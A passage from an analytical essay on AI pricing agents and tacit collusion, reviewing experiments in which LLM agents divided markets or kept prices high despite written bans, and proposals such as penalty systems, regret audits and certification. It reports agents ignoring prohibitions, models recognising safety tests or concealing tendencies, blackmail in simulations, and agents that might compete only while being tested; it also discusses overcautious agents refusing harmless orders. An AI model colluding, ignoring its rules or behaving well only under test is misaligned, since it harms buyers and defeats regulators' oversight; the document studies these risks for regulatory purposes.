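One obedient agent might be enough to prevent the combined harm. If the other shop stays at €36 while the obedient agent charges €30, the other shop makes €432 a day, less than the €512 it would make if both charged €28. If the other shop planned around the obedient agent's rule, its most profitable price would be about €29.14, and the obedient agent would then charge about €28.29. Buyers would pay a little more than the competitive price, but far less than €36. The experiment by Keppo and colleagues gives this idea some support,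 since prices rose less when one of the two agents considered only current profit.

To follow the rule, the agent needs to know its own costs and have a good estimate of how its customers respond to price. It is better placed than a court to make that estimate, because it has the shop's sales records and can try small price changes. It doesn't need to know its rival's costs, or even the competitive price.

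An agent could still get the answer wrong. Suppose both shops charge €28 and sell 32 kettles a day. A shop loses two sales for each euro it adds to its price, but one agent estimates the loss at 1.5. It will then raise its price to about €30.67 and believe that it is competing. An estimate of one lost sale leads to €36, as in the earlier example. An outsider who saw that price couldn't easily tell an honest mistake from a self-serving one, and the mistake would be profitable if the rival's agent made it too.

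Choosing the best price for today is also a crude idea of competition. A new shop may charge very little to attract regular customers, and a shop with too many kettles may cut its price to sell them before a new model arrives. The instruction could allow for this by letting the agent charge less than the rule implies, but not more. Even then, a shop might have an honest reason to charge more today, such as having few kettles left and expecting customers to need them next week.

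So the agent could know roughly what to charge, at least in a simple market where conditions change slowly. But the law doesn't require it to charge that price, and following the rule would cost each shop €64 a day compared with a lasting price of €36. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that every legal constraint on an agent works like a tax on its owner's goals. This rule would have the same effect, even though no law imposes it.

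### Leaving the judgement to agents

An agent that tries to prevent combined harm on partial information will refuse many harmless requests. Suppose an agent handles orders for a chemical supplier, and one order in 10,000 is part of an illegal plan. The agent recognises 90 per cent of the orders that belong to such plans and wrongly suspects 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million orders, it correctly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses 9,999. Access to more of the customer's records would improve these figures, but a customer with an illegal plan has good reason to withhold them.

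In pricing, too much caution can hurt the customers it is meant to protect. An agent may learn that matching a rival's price cuts discourages the rival from cutting prices. If the agent therefore refuses to match any cut, its customers don't get the lower price.

Strict obedience can cause harm even when the agent reads the law correctly. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that constant automated checks could give rarely enforced privacy rules an effect that legislators never intended. They conclude that agents probably shouldn't obey many laws perfectly. That is sensible for a driver rushing to hospital, but it again leaves room for combined harm, because a thousand agents that each take a small, tolerable legal risk may together do something no court would allow.

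Critics may also object to agents judging legality for themselves. Someone has to decide whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and how it should treat laws that divide money between companies and consumers. If the model is popular, that decision would apply in thousands of businesses at once. Human managers and their lawyers make different mistakes from one another, and when they disagree about a doubtful practice, some of them try it and a court eventually rules. If every agent refused the practice, the courts might never get to rule that it was legal. Kolt and colleagues partly share this concern, arguing that AI systems that never contested an accepted reading of the law would create their own problems.

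An agent could refer doubtful cases to a human lawyer. This would suit a hotel deciding whether to adopt a supplier's pricing software, a choice it makes once in several years, but would be impractical for a kettle price that changes several times a day. A lawyer also could not always give a clear answer. For example, the Ninth Circuit left open the question of binding delegation.

An agent may also obey only while someone is watching. Kolt and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems recognised that they were being tested for safety, and others in which systems concealed their real tendencies. They add that training a system to score well on a test of legal compliance may unintentionally teach it to break the law in ways that are hard to detect. They recommend deliberate attempts to provoke violations, review by human experts and monitoring after release.

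Those checks could expose a henchman that pretends to follow the law, but they would not reveal combined harm if the examiners tested each agent alone. A kettle agent might pass a test by refusing an offer to fix prices, refuse every such offer in real use too, and still reach €36 by watching the shop across the street. The three agents in the tax office would also pass, since none of them would knowingly take part in an illegal audit.

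To find such problems, an examiner would have to test agents together, in the combinations they will work in. An owner can arrange this for its own agents, although it may not want to know the result. A kettle shop can't arrange it for its rival's agent, and if the two shops cooperated on the test, they would have to avoid showing each other how they set prices.

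## Do written prohibitions stop agents from coordinating?

An owner who worries about collusion can add a sentence such as "do not collude with competitors" to an agent's instructions. For a kettle shop, that sentence could stop the agent from exchanging messages about prices with the other shop's agent, stop it from punishing the other shop's price cuts, or make it charge less than €36. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others, as the earlier example of two shops with fixed markups shows.

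Most tests so far have measured only the market outcome. The most detailed test uses a market in which firms choose quantities instead of prices.

### Dividing a market without an agreement

In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as the total rises. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had language models run two such firms, both able to make products A and B. Each product's price started at $100 and fell by 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms made, so 60 units sold for $70 each. In one version, the first firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, while the second could make A for $50 and B for $40.

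If each firm chooses its most profitable quantities given the other's choice, it makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper-to-make product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. Either firm could then gain $200 in a single round by also making 20 units of its rival's product, but the rival might retaliate.

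The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. They saw the results of the last 15 rounds and kept notes, but couldn't communicate. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product. Buyers lost about 27 per cent of their consumer surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid.

Lin and colleagues tested six models. Many of them divided the market, but only "a few" also restricted output at buyers' expense, so a divided market doesn't always mean higher prices.

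### A written ban and a system of penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares three conditions in the same kind of market: no rules, a written ban in the agents' prompts, and outside monitoring with penalties. The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each model was paired with a copy of itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 in each.

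The ban prohibited coordinating output with a competitor, restricting output to raise prices, and specialising in some products while leaving others to the competitor. It warned the agents that someone might monitor their decisions, but firms that broke it faced no penalty.

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score combines how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products with how far one firm dominates each product, both relative to the competitive outcome. For example, a run scores 4 if dominance is more than 80 per cent above its competitive level. A complete division of the market puts dominance 86 per cent above that level.

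| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Dominance above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

Penalties lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules, and by 1.21 compared with the ban. Researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large. The ban's effect compared with no rules was about 0.07, which could easily be chance. Ninety runs per condition are enough to rule out a large average benefit from the ban, but not a modest one.

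The ban's effect also varied between models. It lowered the score of the Grok pairs from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of the GPT-5 Mini pairs from 2.93 to 3.60. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so these differences may not be reliable. Penalties lowered the score in all six pairings.

### How the penalty system works

The system consists of published rules and software that applies them. Every firm starts in a state called Active and can move to Warning, Fined and Suspended. Each round works as follows:

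1. A program called the Oracle checks the firms' past quantities and market shares. It looks for firms that change output together, firms whose outputs stay unusually close, dominance of a product by one firm, and specialisation.
2. If the figures cross thresholds that the researchers fixed in advance, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence.
3. The published rules determine which state the firm should move to.
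4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the rules allow the move and applies the penalty.

A warning carries no fine. Fines start at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rise to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm must produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Firms can return to Active by producing a more even mix, and can earn credits that reduce their fines. Apart from suspension, the system never changes a firm's chosen quantities. It gives each agent a notice with both firms' current status, any fines that agent has paid and advice on how to recover.

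The Controller logs each case, the evidence, the change of state, and any fine or credit. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the rules in force. Old entries cannot be changed, so an auditor can check every penalty against the rules.

The researchers' reasoning is that a penalty deters collusion if

p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding,

where p is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty and S is the expected cost of that penalty. In the example above, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round. A fine of 35 per cent of its $1,800 profit is $630, so p must be at least 0.56. If the fine takes the whole profit, 0.2 is enough. The agents don't need to care about the rules, only about money.

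The threat of enforcement alone was not enough to stop agents from coordinating, and they mostly had to experience it first. Enforcement first took effect around the fifth round on average. The system took some action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

### Why did the ban fail?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions don't reliably bind agents under "optimisation pressure", meaning pressure to achieve a goal such as profit. In a companion paper with the same main title, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) give theoretical reasons to expect this. Models may learn goals that differ from the ones their developers intended, and may treat written rules as optional when the rules get in the way of their goals. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues also cite simulations in which models chose blackmail or deception while acknowledging that this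 broke their instructions.

The market experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, because the researchers never varied the pressure. They could have changed how much a firm gains from dividing the market and checked whether the ban worked better when the gain was small. The agents didn't need hidden goals to ignore the ban, because their prompt gave profit as the objective and placed the ban further down, in a section on market governance.

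Weak models could be part of the reason. All three were smaller, cheaper versions from 2025, and a stronger model might notice sooner that its output pattern breaks the rule. But these models changed their behaviour when the notices and fines arrived, so they could at least understand what the system required of them.

The ban's wording is a more serious concern. It names market division but doesn't specify how much specialisation is too much, and it also tells each agent to choose the quantities that maximise its own firm's profit. A firm that makes A more cheaply has a legitimate reason to make mostly A. Even in the competitive outcome, it makes almost twice as much A as B.

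Under the penalty system, by contrast, firms received notices when they were under review, with advice to diversify. The experiment therefore compared a ban alone with a combination of feedback, advice and fines. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would have shown how much the fines mattered. The researchers also tried several versions of the penalty system before the main runs, but only one wording of the ban.

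The scoring raises a different problem. Suppose each firm makes 80 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 5 of the other, a pattern that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say was common in the original version of Lin's experiment. Each product then sells for $57.50, almost $6 less than in the competitive outcome. Buyers are better off, but the run still scores 4 because both firms specialise heavily.

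This seems to matter, judging by the firms' profits. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run, about what they would have earned in 27.6 rounds of competition. One of the published notices comes from round 25, so runs lasted at least that long. Average profit was therefore at most about 11 per cent above the competitive level, and below it if runs lasted 28 rounds or more. Dividing the market completely and charging the monopoly price would have raised profit 25 per cent above the competitive level.

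The agents disobeyed the ban regardless of how the results were scored, because it expressly prohibited specialising and they kept doing it. But the paper doesn't report what buyers paid, so it doesn't establish that the ban failed to protect them or that the penalties succeeded. The scoring also favoured the penalty system, which fined firms for the same patterns that the score measures. A firm could avoid fines by making more of a product that its rival makes more cheaply, which wastes resources.

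### Tests that measure prices

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the pricing market from Fish and colleagues' experiment, where the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. Garra added two sentences to the agents' prompts, warning them that a competition regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. The added sentences contained no prohibition, and Garra never penalized the agents.

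The warning lowered the average price from $1.73 to $1.58 with the wording that had produced the higher prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment. This removed more than half of the rise above the competitive level, but six of the seven runs still ended above that level. With the wording that encouraged undercutting, prices were slightly below the competitive level without the warning and rose from $1.40 to $1.45 with it. Seven runs of one model are too few for a precise estimate, and Garra calls the results exploratory.

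Garra also tested penalties without any warning. Software reduced the profits shown to the agents, and the reduction grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents didn't know about the formula, and nothing in their notes clearly showed that they had worked it out. With the high-price wording, the average price fell to $1.51, but three of the seven runs stayed above the competitive level. The agents received no advice along with the penalties, so this result supports Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' view that penalties work better than words. However, the formula uses the competitive price, which a real regulator wouldn't know.

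Other tests of instructions had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues report that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction not to collude, although the written ban had not improved that model's score in the quantity experiment. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents still tended towards tacit collusion when told not to collude. These results are compatible if an instruction, like Garra's warning, can lower prices without bringing them down to the competitive level. They don't support the claim that written instructions never work.

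The same position paper offers preliminary evidence that researchers can steer an agent towards competitive pricing and that the effect carries over to new situations. Steering goes further than an instruction because it changes how the agent reasons. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training agents on a penalty system's record of warnings and fines, but they haven't tried it yet.

An owner can also influence the outcome without mentioning collusion, as Fish and colleagues found. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, gave two Google Gemini agents control of firms in a Cournot market with two products. They prompted the agents either to outperform their competitor and use aggressive tactics, or to make efficient decisions and balance supply and demand. The firms divided the market completely after two rounds with the efficiency prompt,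 and had partly specialised by the fifth round with the aggressive one.

Jain and Kiran suggest that words such as "efficiency" lead a model to divide the market because business texts often present specialisation as efficient. This is plausible, but they describe only one ten-round trial of each wording, and the prompts differ in several ways. They also report specialisation instead of prices, so their result has the same weakness as the collusion score. Neither prompt included a prohibition, so the experiment can't show whether one would have helped.

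### Punishment and messages

None of these experiments establishes whether an instruction stops agents from punishing price cuts. Garra found that agents kept following each other's prices after the warning. With the high-price wording, an agent charged about 2 cents less when a rival's price had been 10 cents lower in the previous period, with or without the warning. But Tran and Yu showed that an agent can follow a rival's price without punishing price cuts.

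The agents' notes are also inconclusive. Garra counted 1,610 sentences about price wars without the warning and 503 with it. The larger count appears to come from three times as many runs, in which case the rate per run hardly changed. A better test would give only some agents the warning, force a price cut and compare how rivals respond. It would also show whether agents punish price cuts in the first place.

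These experiments also don't test whether an instruction stops agents from sending messages, because the agents had no way to send any. The ban in the quantity experiment told firms not to coordinate through announcements, which they couldn't have made anyway. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment with simulated auctions in which monitoring agents and restricting their messages reduced coordination, but restricting a channel is different from asking agents not to misuse it. Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by giving rival agents a private channel, telling half of them not to discuss prices, and reading what they send.

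## What rules could reach the combined result?

A man named Warren owned a house and a meat market in Johnstown, New York, beside a canal fed by Cayadutta Creek. Mills upstream had drained waste into the creek for six years, and the smell filled his property. He sued 26 mill owners together and asked the court to stop them, although he accepted that any one mill's waste would have done him almost no harm. Several of the owners replied that he could not combine his complaints in one lawsuit because they had acted separately.

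In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), the trial judge, Kellogg, let the case go ahead. The owner of land along a stream may make reasonable use of the water, and what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. If only one mill drained into the creek, it might harm nobody and break no rule. But these drains were permanent and close together, so each owner presumably knew about the others and about the smell they caused together. Kellogg added that a court could, if necessary, treat the owners as if they had acted by common design.

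The owners appealed and lost. Writing for the state's highest court in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, Bartlett (1906) ruled against them without relying on a common design. He cited earlier cases, including one about mining waste in California in which the judge had found "co-operation in fact, if not in intent". He also borrowed an English judge's example, in which one wheelbarrow left on a path bothers nobody but a hundred block it. None of the owners can defend themselves by arguing that a single wheelbarrow does no damage.

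The two rulings established that a court could restrain every mill, though neither ordered the mills to stop, because both dealt only with whether the lawsuit could proceed. Kellogg thought each owner should pay only for the damage it had done, and Bartlett left open whether Warren could have sued them all together for damages alone. An order to stop is easier than an award of damages because the court doesn't have to work out how much of the smell each mill caused.

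The law of nuisance, which protects people's use of their property, had a rule for adding up separate contributions more than a century before the Ninth Circuit refused to add up the Las Vegas hotels' software licences. Warren had a right to reasonably clean water, so the court could treat the dirty water reaching him as a wrong and then ask who had contributed to it. A kettle buyer has no right to the competitive price, so the buyer's loss counts as a wrong only if the sellers have broken a rule.

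### Dividing a limit among many

A lawsuit like Warren's comes after the harm, and an order to stop doesn't set how much waste each mill could safely discharge. Regulators can set those limits in advance. The US Clean Water Act requires states to calculate the largest daily amount of a pollutant that a dirty river or lake can take and still meet its quality standard. States hold back some of that amount as a safety margin and divide the rest among the sources. The river with 40 factories can dilute 100 kilograms a day, so a regulator might hold back 10 kilograms and lower each factory's permit from 3 kilograms to 2.25.

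Fixed shares fail when another factory opens, as in the lake example. The regulator can avoid this by issuing 90 permits for one kilogram each and letting factories trade them, so a newcomer has to buy permits from the others. Trading also moves the cuts to where they cost least. If one factory can remove a kilogram of waste for €10 a day and another for €50, the second can buy a permit from the first for €30 a day, and both are €20 a day better off. The United States has used this method for sulphur dioxide from power stations since 1995, with one permit for each ton.

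A law-following agent can obey a cap of this kind because it only needs to know how many permits its own factory holds, not what the other 39 factories are doing.

This method doesn't suit prices. A regulator can measure the harmless total for a river without knowing anything about the factories' business, but the right price for a kettle depends on the shops' costs and customers. If a kettle's cost to the shops rises from €12 to €18, the competitive price rises from €28 to €32, and a €28 cap would then hold prices below the competitive level. A regulator also can't sensibly give each shop a share of total sales, since dividing up a market's output is what cartels do. The main proposals for pricing agents therefore deal with how agents choose prices, or with the market in which they do so, and don't set a price.

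### Banning the punishment of price cuts

In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer wrote that courts leave parallel pricing alone because they can't devise an enforceable remedy for it, not because it is desirable. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that software removes this obstacle because a court can examine the program that contains an agent's pricing strategy, while a manager's strategy is in the manager's head. Harrington would ban outright any pricing algorithm that rewards rivals for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting, without requiring the authorities to prove an agreement.

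Reaching the combined result would probably require a new rule, although Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, develops a theory under which existing competition law already covers tacit collusion by algorithms. Harrington suggests Section 5 of the FTC Act as a basis. A program feature that serves only to punish price cuts might lack a legitimate business reason, and the absence of such a reason is one of the things the appeals court looked for in the lead additives case.

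A regulator would need access to the agent itself. The regulator could read a Q-learning agent's strategy from the agent's table. A neural network's code reveals very little about its strategy, so the regulator would have to give the network invented situations that differ only in the rival's past prices, and record its responses. The forced price cut described earlier is a test of this kind. But an agent keeps learning, so the version a regulator tests today may differ from the one that set last year's prices.

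Critics worry that such a ban would lose the benefits of pricing software, which can estimate demand, respond quickly to changes in stock or cost, and tailor prices to customers. Harrington replies that none of these tasks requires an agent to influence its rivals' future prices. Some even make collusion harder, because random price experiments disrupt coordination and rivals can't easily monitor prices that differ from customer to customer.

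That reply is convincing for price wars but less so for price matching. In the kettle market, a shop that maximises today's profit lowers its price by 25 cents for each euro its rival cuts. A shop that promises to match any lower price cuts by the full euro, and customers generally like such promises. A ban that covers matching outlaws an ordinary retail practice, but exempting it leaves agents one of the simplest ways to discourage price cuts.

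Harrington wants research to settle where to draw the line. Economists would run learning agents in many simulated markets, look for features the agents have when prices are high but not when they are competitive, and then rerun the simulations with those features banned. He would judge a ban by the chance that it catches a colluding agent divided by the chance that it catches a competing one. Suppose a ban catches 80 per cent of colluding agents and 4 per cent of competing ones, a ratio of 20. A narrower ban that catches 30 per cent of colluding agents and 1 per cent of competing ones has a better ratio, 30, but lets most collusion continue, so a regulator shouldn't choose a ban by this ratio alone.

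High prices that don't depend on punishment, such as those from fixed markups or from agents that never try lowering their prices, would stay legal. Harrington accepts this because he defines collusion by reward and punishment, not by price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without threats.

Only one of the nine general-purpose models in Tran and Yu's pricing tests punished price cuts. If shops mostly use models like the other eight, a ban on such punishment would leave most of their high prices in place.

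### Auditing regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose to examine a seller's results instead of its software. Their test rests on the idea that a seller who always charges roughly the most profitable price, given what its rivals are charging, isn't colluding. They measure the distance from that standard as regret, which is the extra profit a seller would have made by correcting its own past prices. A correction has the form "whenever you charged this price, charge that one instead", and it leaves the rivals' prices as they were. Over T days,

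regret = (1/T) × the sum of (profit at the corrected price − actual profit),

using whichever correction gains the most.

Suppose both kettle shops charged €36 for 50 days and €28 for another 50. On the €28 days, a shop could not have done better. On the €36 days, it made €576 a day but would have made €648 at €30. The best correction is to charge €30 whenever it charged €36, which gains €72 on half the days, so the shop's regret averages €36 a day. If it had charged €36 throughout, its regret would have been €72 a day.

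The test has to consider each price separately. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, converted here to euros, an item costs a seller €10 to make. The seller can recognise buyers who value the item little. It charges them €30 and charges everyone else €66, the same as its rival. No single price for all buyers would have earned it more, so it would pass a weaker test that considers only single prices. But it would have earned more by charging €60 wherever it charged €66, so it fails the stricter test.

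Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the weaker test fails even when no seller has private information, because one seller can lead the other into high prices while both pass. The coin-tossing seller described earlier would fail the stricter test. With its rival at €99, it averages €25 a day, but it could make €98 a day by always charging €98. Fixed markups and misread demand also produce regret. The audit therefore covers many of the high prices that a ban on punishment misses.

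An auditor needs the seller's prices and sales, but not its program, and has to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. In the original version, the agent picks each price at random from a list, gives every price at least a small chance, and records those chances. If a shop charges €30 on a random 5 per cent of days, its sales on those days indicate what it could have sold at €30 on the others. Sellers may dislike charging prices they consider foolish, so the 2025 version lets them leave some out. For those prices, the auditor makes the assumption least favourable to the seller that fits the data. For example, if a shop has never tried €30 but sold 40 kettles at €28, the auditor assumes it could have sold 40 at €30.

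The auditor also doesn't need to know the seller's exact cost. From a range of possible costs, it uses the one that makes the seller look best. If the regulator accepts that a kettle costs between €10 and €14, a shop that charges €36 when its rival does too still has a regret of €50 a day. But if the range extends to €24, the regret falls to zero, because a competing shop with a cost of €24 would charge €36. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness with Q-learning agents, which failed the audit when the range of costs was narrow and passed when it extended far beyond the true cost. They conclude that regulators would sometimes have to investigate what costs are reasonable in a particular market.

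The audit requires sellers to do what Turner and Breyer thought no court could order. A shop that keeps its price at €36 because it correctly expects its rival to match any cut is acting sensibly but fails the audit. Hartline and colleagues answer that sellers can comply, because programmers already have algorithms whose regret shrinks towards zero whatever the rivals do. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise presents the audit as a way for a regulator to require algorithms that provably reach competitive outcomes. Sellers could therefore obey such an order, but they would give up the profit they make from anticipating each other.

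The audit would also fail some innocent sellers. A shop that misreads demand fails even if the mistake is honest, which Hartline and colleagues accept because better algorithms are available. Their definition of regret includes profit lost by charging too little, so a new shop with very low opening prices could also fail. A regulator could fix that by counting only corrections that lower the price. Changing costs are a harder problem, because the method assumes that a seller's cost stays the same throughout the audit, and few shops pay the same wholesale price for long.

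### Certifying agents in advance

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring agents to pass a test before they make decisions that affect markets. A firm that wants to use an agent would have to show that the agent doesn't undermine competition. If it couldn't, the regulator would assume that the firm intended to collude.

The paper sets out what a test would need but does not design a full one. Examiners would keep the test markets secret and replace them often, so that developers couldn't train agents to pass. They would pair the agent with copies of itself and with a range of other agents, some known to collude and some known to compete, because an agent's prices can depend heavily on its partner. They would judge the agent by its prices and profits, not its explanations. The certificate would apply to one fixed set of instructions,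 and a firm that changed them or trained the agent further would lose the certificate.

The paper's experiments show why a test can't rely on profits alone. In a market with a competitive price of about $1.47, small DeepSeek agents told to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average and captured 44 per cent of the monopoly gain. When the researchers also told them to avoid collusion, they captured only 19 per cent, but their average price rose to $1.90. Judged by profits alone, this would look like an improvement, even though buyers paid more. The paper therefore proposes that certified agents also charge close to the competitive price.

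To justify requiring a certificate for software but not for a shopkeeper who watches rivals, the paper relies on its claim, discussed earlier, that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it difficult and unstable. Even if that were the law's only reason, the argument would support restrictions only on agents that coordinate reliably, which is narrower than the paper's proposal. Models differ widely in how reliably they coordinate, so a presumption that every reasoning agent colludes would make shops with harmless agents pay for testing.

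An examiner would need the agent, its instructions and a simulated market with a known demand formula. The simulated market makes measurement easy, but critics' main objection is that behaviour in a simple simulation may not carry over to a real market. The position paper replies that this objection would discredit any simulation, and that real markets probably make collusion easier because sellers meet repeatedly and demand follows predictable patterns. But sellers also enter and leave real markets, and Calvano and colleagues found that this weakened collusion considerably.

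An agent might also recognise the test and compete only while it lasts, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. The paper suggests looking inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. Hartline and colleagues avoid the problem by auditing data from real use. Certification can prevent harm before it starts, whereas an audit needs a long record of prices that customers have already paid.

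The rule about fixed instructions could be expensive. A shop may rewrite its agent's instructions every few weeks, and developers replace their models within months. A large retailer could afford to certify each version, but a small one might have to keep using an old agent or set its prices by hand. The paper discusses broader certificates that would cover a model across many uses. These would be cheaper, but less informative about any particular shop.

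### Changing the market

A competition authority can also ask whether the market works badly, instead of examining the agents' conduct. The UK's market investigations can lead to such orders even when no firm has broken the law. An investigation normally has to finish within 18 months, but can be extended by six. The predecessor of the Competition and Markets Authority used this power in 2009 to make the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its Scottish airports.

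Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in November 2023, through Section 32f of its competition act. The authority must first complete an inquiry into the sector and find a significant and continuing disruption of competition. The section lists parallel conduct among the possible forms of disruption, so it could apply to two agents that have learned to match each other. The authority can order firms to change how they do business or, as a last resort, break up firms with great market power. It opened its first case under the section in 2025, over concerns about the use of published price reports in wholesale fuel. The United States has no equivalent general power.

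To act against the kettle shops, an authority would need evidence about prices, costs and the obstacles facing new sellers, but not about whether the agents punish price cuts or add a fixed markup. It would still have to choose a remedy that works. One obvious remedy, making each shop wait before it responds to the other's price, would be weak. The wait makes undercutting more attractive because the extra profit lasts longer, but by the earlier calculation, a shop that gives next year's profit a weight of 0.9 would gain by cutting its price from €36 only if its rival had to wait about six years.

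In 2011, Austria limited petrol stations to one price rise a day, at noon, and let them cut prices at any time. The rule makes prices easier for drivers to compare, but it doesn't delay retaliation, because a station can still respond to a cut immediately. For the kettle shops, a better remedy might be to make it easier for a third shop to open.

By contrast, a delay does help when many agents sell shares at the same moment. US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. The pause gives people time to check whether the price makes sense, and nobody has to work out whose agent sold first.

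Firms complain that such powers punish them for obeying the law, since they can't know in advance that an authority will object to their market. The usual answer is that the authority's orders apply only to future conduct, with no fines for past prices, and that the shops can challenge them in court. This answer is fair when the remedy is modest, but less reassuring to a firm that has to sell part of its business.

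### Who should carry the duty?

The position paper puts the burden on the firm that uses an agent. The firm chooses the instructions, holds the records of costs and sales, and can switch the agent off. But it also profits from high prices, so a regulator can't rely on its goodwill, and a small shop may not know how to test a language model.

The model's developer knows how to test it, and one correction can reach every shop that uses it. But the developer usually knows nothing about a shop's costs, customers or rivals, so it couldn't guarantee the price of any particular product. A rule could sensibly require the developer to test whether its model punishes rivals for cutting prices or sets high prices, and to publish the results.

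If both shops sell through an online marketplace, the marketplace sees more of their prices and sales than either shop does. Hartline and colleagues point out that a marketplace that offers pricing software could record the costs sellers enter and require prices to be competitive for those costs. That would narrow the gap in the audit, though sellers could still enter false costs. A marketplace may also have a mild interest in lower prices. With a 10 per cent commission, it earns €179.20 a day when both kettle shops charge €28 and €172.80 when they charge €36. But it must not use one seller's private data to guide another's prices, or it could become the hub of a conspiracy.

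Many agents do not share a marketplace. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, systems in which several organisations accept shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. Each step moves control further from the individual owner. The kettle shops on an ordinary street, whose agents read each other's websites, are in an open environment. Only a public authority could impose an audit on both.

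### Agents with one owner

The table compares how the four proposals would treat rival shops and a single company that owns both.

| | Rivals' agents punish price cuts | Rivals' agents add a fixed markup | One owner charges €36 in both shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on punishment | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| Regret audit | Fail | Fail | Pass, if the auditor treats the shops as one firm |
| Certification | No certificate | No certificate | Unclear, because the tests assume rival firms |
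| Market investigation | Authority can order changes | Authority can order changes | Authority can order changes, including a sale |

A cap on pollution works the same way whether the factories have one owner or forty, because the effect on the river depends only on the total. The result of a pricing audit, however, depends on who owns the shops. If one of two jointly owned shops cuts its price from €36 to €30, it makes €72 more a day, but the other shop loses €144. An auditor that looked at the first shop alone would find regret of €72 a day, while one that looked at both would find that the owner was already charging its most profitable prices.

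The auditor therefore has to know who owns what. This could help with the problem Reid and colleagues raise, in which one party poses as many independent sellers in a marketplace. These sellers would fail the audit unless their owner disclosed that they belonged together. Once the owner did so, the marketplace could apply its checks on competition.

A ban on punishment wouldn't affect a single owner, whose agents have no need to threaten each other. An audit of the whole company wouldn't lower the price either, since a monopolist charges €36 without any collusion. Of the four proposals, only a market investigation could lower the price, by making the company sell one of its shops. The two shops would then be rivals again, but their agents could learn to charge €36 unless the authority also dealt with how they set prices.
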